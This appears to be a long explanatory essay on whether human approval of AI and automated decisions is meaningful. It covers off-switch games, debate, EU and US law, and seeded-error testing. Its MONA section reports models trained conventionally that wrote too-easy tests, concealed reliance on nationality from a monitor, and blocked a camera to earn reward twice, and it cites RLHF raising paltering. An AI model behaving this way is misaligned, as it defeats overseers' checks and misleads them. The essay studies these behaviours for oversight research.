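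*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern in statements that mislead without being plainly false. It compared how often a model used empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements) before and after RLHF. After training, evaluators gave more than 80 percent of its responses the top rating, but all four became much more common on one of the benchmarks, Marketplace. An official who checked every sentence of a brief for accuracy could still miss paltering.

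### When asking is worthwhile for the machine

A system that learns only from approval gains when a person approves its action and loses when they refuse, whether or not the refusal was justified. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a machine that tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person's answer.

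Suppose building the wall has a 70 percent chance of leaving the city 60 better off and a 30 percent chance of leaving it 40 worse off. Building without asking is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 30 on average, and switching off is worth 0. An official who knows which case holds would approve only the good wall, so waiting for her answer is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 on average. This is 12 more than building without asking, because her refusals prevent an average harm of 0.3 × 40 = 12.

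More generally, let U be the value of the action to her. With a perfectly rational person, waiting gains the machine

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

over its best choice without her. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. The machine has a reason to keep its off switch working because her answer tells it something it doesn't know.

The gain shrinks if she makes mistakes, and it can become a loss:

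| How the official answers | Average value of asking her |
|---|---|
| Always correctly | 42 |
| Correctly 90 percent of the time | 36.6 |
| Correctly 75 percent of the time | 28.5 |
| By approving whatever the brief recommends | 30 |
| By tossing a coin | 15 |

Since building without asking is worth 30, she must be right at least 78 percent of the time for asking to be the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. The machine's confidence also matters. If it is certain that the wall is good, her answer can't help, and any chance that she mistakenly refuses makes asking worse than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that making the machine extremely uncertain wouldn't solve the problem either,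 because it would defer to her so much that it would be too inefficient to be useful.

The fourth row describes a rubber stamp. If the machine's brief always persuades the official to sign, asking is worth 30, the same as not asking. If the request also takes an hour of her time, a machine that served her interests would do better not to ask. It gains the extra 12 only if its brief leaves her able to refuse the bad wall. A system rewarded for approvals has the opposite incentive, because a brief that always persuades her earns the most reward.

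### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be old or new, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works on only one of the two, again with equal probability, and only the machine knows which. These are the values of running the code:

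| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks but can't tell her which code it has, she does best to approve only when she has the new system, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a machine that completely shares her aims should sometimes act without asking her.

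If it can tell her which code it has, she can approve exactly the two matching cases. That is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which makes always asking the best policy. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always leave the decision to a rational person if it can tell her everything it has observed. Partial communication is less reliable, and in some cases it means the machine does best by asking her less.

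They also prove that if the person knows nothing relevant that the machine doesn't, there is a best policy in which the machine never asks. An official who has read only the brief is close to that position on the wall's engineering. But she may know how much extra flooding in the next town the council would accept, which the agents don't. Asking her is therefore useful, as long as she can learn from the brief that the wall would cause that flooding.

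*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how a useful warning can fail to reach a person when both sides want the same result. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether a bracket is damaged, but the robot can't tell how much the operator minds dropped loads. The operator can't inspect the bracket. For an operator who minds, the action has a value of 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and she thinks there is a 30 percent chance of damage. Her expected gain is 49, so she would approve.

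Suppose that the bracket is damaged. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and the robot can calculate that the operator would approve anyway, so it goes ahead without asking. She would have stopped it if she had understood a request as a warning. If both know that the robot asks only when something is wrong, the request gives her enough reason to refuse. Even with a 50 percent chance that the operator minds, this rule is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more per proposal than never asking. Without this rule, she could still learn from falling loads, but the losses would be much greater.

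Tong suggests designing the interface to make requests credible, for example by keeping them rare. Claude Code's permission prompts, nearly all of which users approve, give little warning by comparison. Tong's result depends on the robot sharing the operator's aims, but a system rewarded for approvals would lose reward by sending a signal that leads the operator to refuse.

### Approving steps by foresight

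In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly after careful thought, instead of the action it expects to have the best outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a similar idea into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") and tested it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it. Suppose the flood agents first survey the ground and then write a brief, and a reviewer scores both. She gives a thorough survey 8 and a narrow one 7. The thorough survey finds problems, so she gives the brief that follows it only 6, but she gives the brief that follows a narrow survey 9. The totals are 14 for the thorough survey and 16 for the narrow one, so ordinary training teaches the agents to survey narrowly. The reviewer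 preferred the thorough survey, but her later approval of the brief outweighed that preference.

MONA trains each step only on its own reward, so it compares 8 with 7 and favours the thorough survey. The agents can still learn to plan, because the reviewer's score for a step includes her forecast of how useful that step will be later. Ordinary training maximizes the current reward plus the expected sum of all later ones, whereas MONA replaces that sum with the overseer's approval of the step, which must not depend on what actually happens next.

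Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for each. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

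The second setting involved loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than was possible without using nationality. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced this model's accuracy. The MONA version scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change had little effect on it. A reviewer who relied on the monitor would have thought both versions were fair.

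The third was a simple grid game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Agents trained to plan far ahead learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice, while agents trained with MONA did not. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, agents had to plan somewhat further ahead to do the task well.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan setting, the researchers scored each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from it. The trained model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible without waiting to see its results.

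That restriction can also prevent a system from learning good strategies that reviewers don't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move, since no reviewer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They intended MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

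MONA also leaves in place the incentive that Wen and colleagues studied, because it only removes the reward for tricks that need several steps, and a misleading brief can win approval in one. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed reducing single-step flattery by showing raters the simulated consequences of an AI system's advice before they score it, whereas MONA relies on the rater's foresight. A rater who sees the simulated wall sink will mark down a confident brief about the soil. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that feedback based on outcomes can reward several-step tricks again, as it did in the loan experiment. They prefer to keep approval based on foresight and use other methods to help the reviewer judge each step.

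### Debate before a judge

Debate is one of those methods. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person chooses the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. They expected lying would usually be harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who couldn't find a fault alone could recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. If one system argued for the flood wall and another for the basin, the second would have a reason to raise the doubt about the eastern ground that the coordinating agent left out.

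Early tests of debate with human judges had mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that reading short debates did not help people answer questions about a passage. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges of debates between humans were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges of debates between AIs were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

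The debaters in these experiments could read a passage that the judge could not. By quoting it, they could give the judge facts she lacked, which is easier than helping her follow reasoning beyond her ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found debate can do worse than having the judge answer directly when she has the same material as the debaters.

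*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 assessed factual claims about it, with help from either a debate or a single AI adviser. Debate raised overall accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, with gains of about 7 points in both groups. Among judges with mainstream views, a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 percent. When the adviser disagreed with these judges' initial beliefs, accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent.

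The newest experiment with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), recorded what judges believed before each debate, which separates the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. The paper also claims that the benefit carries over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the p-value for that result is 1.0, so the experiment gives no statistical support for this. Weaker AI models acting as judges became more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others.

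### Letting the debaters agree

Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative in which the two systems try to settle their disagreement. In each of up to five rounds, both identify the crux, the specific claim their disagreement depends on, and each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They tested this on 620 expert-level questions where two AI systems had disagreed and one was right. The judges were weaker AI models that averaged 19.6 percent without help.

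The judges were right 62.1 percent of the time after this procedure and 49.2 percent after an ordinary debate. Guessing between the two answers would have scored 50 percent, so the ordinary debates did not help them choose. But always following the stronger system in each pair would have scored 64.6 percent, slightly more than this procedure. The procedure's advantage over debate was largest for the weakest judges. In a separate comparison, stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

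The judge also had very little influence. The two systems nearly always ended up agreeing, and one of the judge models adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. More than a third of those agreements were wrong. By the definition used for the flood official, this judge was almost a perfect rubber stamp, because removing it would have changed hardly any answers. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap" and warn that it could lead people to rely too much on AI. The experiment included no human judges, who might have disagreed more often.

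### Swayed judges and shared blind spots

Developers who train AI debaters to win are still training them to gain a judge's approval, although each debater now has an opponent with a reason to expose false claims. The COVID-19 experiment found that an adviser with no opponent can be worse than no help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study in which judges agreed with a single AI adviser more often when it was a stronger model, and became less accurate as a result.

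Debate may not be enough if the systems become much more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarizes a 2025 study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues compared forms of oversight across four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

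Debaters can also expose only the faults that at least one of them can find. Kohli's nine AI judges ran on different models but made many of the same mistakes, and two debaters on the same model may share even more. Jiang and colleagues paired different models and still found many agreement traps. Different models would not help the flood official if both debaters relied on the same ground survey. If that survey covered only the western stretch, the debater arguing for the basin might never find the weakness in the east, and she would hear them argue about cost instead.

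## How the law tells review from formality, and who takes the blame

Someone who signs whatever an AI system recommends may barely improve a decision, but her signature can change which law applies to it. In the European Union, people have a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone, so a company may be able to avoid the rule by having a person approve the decision at the last step. Regulators and judges have therefore had to work out when that person's involvement is enough to take the decision outside the rule.

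### Token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any decision about an individual that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must provide its own safeguards.

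The word "solely" creates a loophole. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if the person involved routinely applies a machine's output without any real influence on the result. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect organisations to record how far a person takes part and at what stage.

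This standard covers authority, competence and evidence, three of the conditions for meaningful approval. It doesn't require that the reviewer have good alternatives, or that the decision reach her before it becomes too difficult to refuse.

The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision instead.

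### A credit score as a decision

The *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) of the CJEU, the EU's highest court, considers what happened before the final sign-off. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to share her data and delete entries she considered wrong. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

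SCHUFA knew how it had calculated OQ's score, but it claimed that only the lender had made a decision. If that was right, only the lender owed OQ an explanation, and lenders generally don't know how the agency produces its scores.

The judges held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a determining role in what the bank does. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer's application in almost all cases where the score was low. The judges reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would let organisations get around the article by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, so a bank employee's signature on the refusal did not take the score outside Article 22.

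The judges looked for what Aghion and Tirole call real authority and gave little weight to who held formal authority. The ruling also puts legal duties on the preparer, who has the information an affected person needs. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

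The SCHUFA ruling covers a score only if others draw "strongly" on it, and the judges set no threshold. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the judges relied on the German court's description for this part of the reasoning. Agreement with a score doesn't by itself show how much someone relied on it. Suppose a loan officer refuses 95 of 100 low-scoring applicants. If she would have refused 90 of them after reading their files without the score, the score changed 5 outcomes, but if she would have refused only 30, it changed 65. A court that sees only the 95 refusals can't tell which case it is looking at.

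Article 22 can also apply to a shortlist of people. In the recruitment design where a threshold rejects most applicants unseen, each rejection is probably a solely automated decision, even though a manager chooses who gets the job. Where the recruiter and the manager still meet but start from the AI ranking, the ranking itself might count as a decision under the SCHUFA ruling if they nearly always follow it.

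### The Uber and Ola drivers

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether having two people make the final decision was enough to make human review more than a formality. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Under Uber's protocols, these employees had to examine other facts as well as the software's findings.

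WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, reports that the lower court had accepted this arrangement as human intervention because the two employees had to agree. The appeal court disagreed about three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. According to Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, the court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber said staff had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account, which nobody disputed, and the judges found it plausible that a person had actually intervened.

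Two reviewers and a written protocol did not persuade the court, because Uber could not show what the reviewers had contributed. The interview is a useful sign of real review, since it gave staff a chance to learn information the software didn't have. But it doesn't prove that they listened, and elsewhere a reviewer might find a software error by studying trip records without speaking to anyone.

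On the same day, the court ruled in two related cases, one of them against Ola, another ride-hailing company. In the three rulings, it treated several routine processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices and calculating a driver's "fraud probability score". Some of these shape a later decision, as a credit score does. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Ola case reports that Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a court later found Uber had not complied with the ruling and ordered €584,000 in penalty payments.

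In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other account closures. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary or permanent suspensions for low customer ratings.

Reuters reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the case concerns events from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber will appeal. The company denies ever automating permanent account closures. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If the authority is right that there was no review, this case is legally simpler than the 2023 case, because nobody has to judge the quality of a review.

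### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the GDPR, courts and regulators judge whether a person took a real part in a decision after it has been made. The EU's AI Act instead sets oversight requirements that apply before an organisation uses a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many systems for hiring, lending and public benefits. Its Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while in use.

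The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

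Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the opinion piece *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how to meet the Act's requirement or who the person should be. The Act does describe what that person needs, but it leaves the choice to each deployer and sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest demand, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still approve a dangerous command at the fiftieth prompt.

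Article 14 of the Act covers a screening tool even if a person makes the final choice, and the overseer must be able to override the tool's output. Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, provided they pose no significant risk of harm and do not materially influence the outcome. But a system on the high-risk list can't use this exemption if it profiles individuals, so a tool that ranks job applicants by their personal traits is still covered.

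These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for agents designed to work largely without people. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Responsibility can also be hard to assign when one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it.

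### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which gives a court some reason to look at a score that an approver followed. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

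These rules have applied since February 2026. They make solely automated decisions easier to use than under EU law, because organisations now need one of the three exceptions only when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

California's privacy regulator adopted a more detailed definition of human involvement in 2025. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets this standard, a business that uses the system for a significant decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing, must notify people and usually let them opt out. In some cases, the business can offer an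 appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead of an opt-out. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

An earlier draft also covered systems whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer used as the main reason for choosing someone. The regulator dropped that part in 2025 after businesses objected that the rules were too broad. The final rules don't cover a system if a reviewer does the required analysis, even if she follows its score every time. Under SCHUFA, by contrast, the score itself could count as a decision.

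Separate California rules on discrimination at work, in force since October 2025, cover even systems that only help people make employment decisions. An employer that uses software to filter CVs can therefore be liable if the filtering is discriminatory, even if a manager chooses carefully among the remaining applicants.

| Rule | Does it reach steps before the signature? | In force? |
|---|---|---|
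| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, if a score largely determines the result or a cut rejects people | Yes |
| AI Act Article 14 | Yes, for the output of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK automated-decision rules | Partly, because profiling is relevant to the test | Yes |
| California privacy rules | Mostly not, if a qualified person reviews the output | Yes, with a compliance deadline in January 2027 |
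| California employment rules | Yes, for discrimination | Yes |

These rules deal less with how a question is framed than with how options are cut. Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to covering framing, because it requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their assumptions about what their training data measure. That could expose a bad proxy, such as using arrests to measure crime, but it gives the approver no right to change the question. US environmental law tries to tie review to how much an organisation has already spent, but none of these rules does.

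Most of them would not apply to the flood plan. The agents cut nine engineering measures without evaluating any individual, so there is no one in OQ's position to complain under Article 22. A planning study for a wall is probably not on the AI Act's high-risk list either. The official's protection against a bad shortlist would have to come from planning law or the city's own rules.

### Green's case against requiring oversight

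All these laws assume that meaningful human review is worth having. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green questioned that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, based on a survey of 41 policies. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Governments require human oversight because they expect people to catch an algorithm's errors and biases.
2. People mostly can't do this. They follow bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the result worse.
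3. The requirement therefore gives much less protection than it promises.
4. The promise still makes flawed or controversial systems seem acceptable, so governments adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected.
5. When a system fails, the people who built and chose it can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.

Green concludes that a requirement for human oversight can do more harm than having none. This doesn't follow from the first three steps, because a weak reviewer who catches one error in ten is still better than no reviewer if she costs little and adds no errors of her own. The conclusion needs the fourth step, which compares the reviewed system with no system at all instead of with the same system without a reviewer.

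Suppose an agency's existing manual process makes 60 harmful errors a year. A new AI system would make 100, and a reviewer would catch 20 of them, leaving 80. If the law requires a reviewer, everyone feels reassured and the agency adopts the system. If it doesn't, there is a probability p that critics will block the system, which leaves the old 60 errors. Otherwise the system runs unchecked and makes 100. The expected number of errors without the requirement is

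60p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 40p

This is below 80 if p is greater than one half, in which case the requirement does more harm than good. But if the reviewer could catch 40 errors instead of 20, the requirement would never raise the expected number of errors. Green's conclusion therefore depends on how well people review and how likely the system is to fail politically without human review.

The evidence for the second step is strong where reviewers work quickly through many similar cases. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands, and participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment largely followed biased recommendations. Overrides can also introduce bias. Kentucky judges deciding bail received a risk score and a recommended default, and Alex Albright found that they overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

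Yet people can sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose software had shown some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Information from the calls and other records gave them a way to notice that a score didn't fit. Green's second step is therefore too broad if it means that people can never oversee algorithms.

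The evidence for the fourth step is mainly policies and court cases. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use such scores, with written warnings about their limits, partly because judges could weigh other evidence and disregard the score. It indicated that a sentence determined by the score would raise constitutional problems. The judge's discretion helped make the tool acceptable, as Green would predict. But we can't tell from one case how often governments would give up a system if they couldn't promise human review. That probability, p in the example, is the least certain part of the argument.

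Article 22 of the GDPR also gives companies a reason to add a weak reviewer, because it stops applying once a person's involvement is real enough. Uber first won its case by pointing to two reviewers, but on appeal it could not show what they had contributed. The stricter test makes a token review less useful to companies, but only if somebody sues or a regulator investigates.

### The moral crumple zone

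The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the shift of blame in Green's fifth step. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Her 2019 paper illustrates the idea with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. After both, public attention focused more on operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems they had to take over in an emergency.

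A later example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian struck by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Arizona in 2018. The car had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and intervene. US accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

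Vasquez was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road. But investigators found failures on both sides, and the criminal penalty fell on the person at the last step. In a 2020 experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants judged hypothetical crashes of cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

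The law doesn't have to assign blame this way. In the SCHUFA and Uber cases, the duties and penalties fell on the companies, and no court punished the bank staff or the risk team. The fifth step is therefore well supported as something that can happen, but organisations can prevent some of it by assigning an owner to each decision made before the signature. If the flood wall sinks, the official's name will be on the approval, but the record should also name whoever let a coordinating agent report a 30 percent risk as "feasible".

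### Reasons to keep a named approver

Responsibility can also improve the work. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors if they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A named approver may also deter preparers from submitting weak proposals, as the surveillance court may do. But both effects depend on the approver being able to find faults. If the official can't check the ground survey, she may respond to the threat of blame only by asking for more signatures.

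A second benefit is that the affected person has somebody to talk to. A driver can explain to staff that a road closure caused a long detour, which a fraud score may treat as cheating. An organisation could provide this benefit without having a person approve every decision in advance, by letting the machine act and employing capable people to hear appeals. Appeals cost less because staff study only the disputed cases, but they come too late for someone who can't afford a week without income. They also don't help people who don't complain, and Cigna expected few of its patients to appeal.

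Approvers do sometimes catch errors, as in Allegheny County and perhaps in Michigan's unemployment cases. Green would require each agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to give evidence that its own proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

This standard is higher than Article 14's, because good training and a stop button would not be enough without evidence that reviewers use them well. It would also delay useful systems, and an agency might run its tests on unusually easy cases. For a benefits system that handles thousands of similar claims, the delay could do little harm compared with the harm that years of worthless reviews might conceal. A city choosing one flood wall has no comparable set of past cases, so it would have to test its approval process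 on other projects or on plans with deliberate faults.

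## How to find out whether an approval step does anything

The most direct test of an approval step is to give the approver a plan with a known fault, called a seeded error, and see whether she rejects it. The city could take the brief for an old drainage project, replace its ground survey with one that covers only half the site, and send it to the official with her ordinary work. A colleague who knows about the fault would have to be ready to stop the plan if she signs it.

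A careful approver can still miss a fault. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, catching errors depends on how detectable they are, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. The city should therefore first ask an engineer with plenty of time to look for the fault in the same brief. If the engineer can't find it either, the city needs to improve the brief, because replacing the official wouldn't help.

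### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the official misses all 20 seeded errors in a test. Her true catch rate, the share of such errors she would stop in the long run, may still be above zero. If she catches each one independently with probability p, she misses all 20 with probability (1 − p)^20. This falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

so 14 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on her catch rate. Five misses in a row would leave the bound at 45 percent, and sixty would bring it down to 5.

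A city that only wants to tell a very weak reviewer from a moderately good one needs fewer trials. It sets a pass mark in advance and counts the catches:

| Errors planted | Catches needed to pass | Chance that a 10% reviewer passes | Chance that a 50% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3.8% | 14.5% |
| 13 | 4 | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 0.6% |

Thirteen errors are enough to keep the chance of each kind of mistake below 5 percent. Distinguishing a 40 percent catch rate from a 50 percent one with the same confidence would take more than 250 errors.

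Even thirteen tests would take one official more than five years if she signs one plan a month and one in five is a test. The city could pool results from several officials, but a pooled catch rate of 50 percent might mean that half of them catch every fault and the other half catch none. Testing with twenty versions of the same fault would also reveal little about whether officials catch other faults.

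An official who refuses every plan has a perfect catch rate, so the test has to include sound plans too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment with 290 people on different ways of presenting AI advice, uses two measures that separate judgement from strictness. Sensitivity, d′, is how well someone tells faulty cases from sound ones. The criterion, c, is how readily they raise an alarm. If H is the share of faulty plans a reviewer refuses, F the share of sound plans she refuses, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

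d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose one official refuses 50 percent of faulty plans and 5 percent of sound ones, while another refuses 90 percent and 36 percent. Both have a d′ of about 1.64, so they tell faulty plans from sound ones equally well, but the second is much stricter (c is 0.82 for the first official and −0.46 for the second). Among 100 plans of which 10 are faulty, the first refuses 5 faulty plans and about 4 sound ones, while the second refuses 9 faulty plans and about 32 sound ones. The second official does more good only if approving a faulty plan is at least seven times as harmful as refusing a sound one.

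### False weapons in airport scans

Airports run seeded-error tests on live work. In threat image projection, software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the scan of a real passenger's bag. The US Transportation Security Administration has tens of thousands of these images, according to its page *Covert Testing*. They can appear in the scan of any carry-on bag at any time.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that projected threat images make threats less rare, so screeners should miss fewer of them. The images also give screeners frequent feedback, which real threats almost never do, and produce a hit rate for each screener. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

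The airport in this study had an average hit rate of 88 percent, and earlier studies reported about 80 to 90 percent. But that rate only measures how often screeners catch false images, and some of those are recognisably fake. When 51 professional screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 8 percent of images projected onto bags and 65 percent of those projected onto loose items in a tray. Screeners who learn to recognise the flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

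Undercover tests gave very different results. In 2015 ABC News reported that US screeners had missed mock weapons or explosives in 67 of 70 attempts by government investigators to bring them through checkpoints, a catch rate of 4 percent (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1 to 12 percent). Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate of around 80 percent in a later round.

These results come from different countries and measure different things. A projected image tests whether a person looking at a screen notices a weapon, while an undercover test covers the equipment, the procedures and the staff together. In one of the 70 tests, screeners patted down an investigator and missed a fake explosive taped to his back, a failure that no projected image could have revealed. Likewise, faults planted in the flood brief would test how well the official reads it, but not whether the agents had dropped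 a good measure before writing it.

US experience also shows how organisations can waste test results. GAO's 2016 report *Aviation Security* found that airports had submitted incomplete data on projected images every year from 2009 to 2014, and that the TSA had not analysed the data nationally. The TSA had also concluded that the pass rates from one of its undercover programmes probably overstated screeners' real performance. One risk, GAO later noted, was that some testers kept returning to the same airports, where staff might recognise them. The TSA's inspection office then began choosing airports at random and ran 280 tests of a single scenario, enough to estimate a catch rate to within about 6 percentage points.

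Better measurement did not fix the vulnerabilities the tests found. According to GAO's 2019 report *Aviation Security*, inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities since 2015 to a new process for resolving them, but the process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018.

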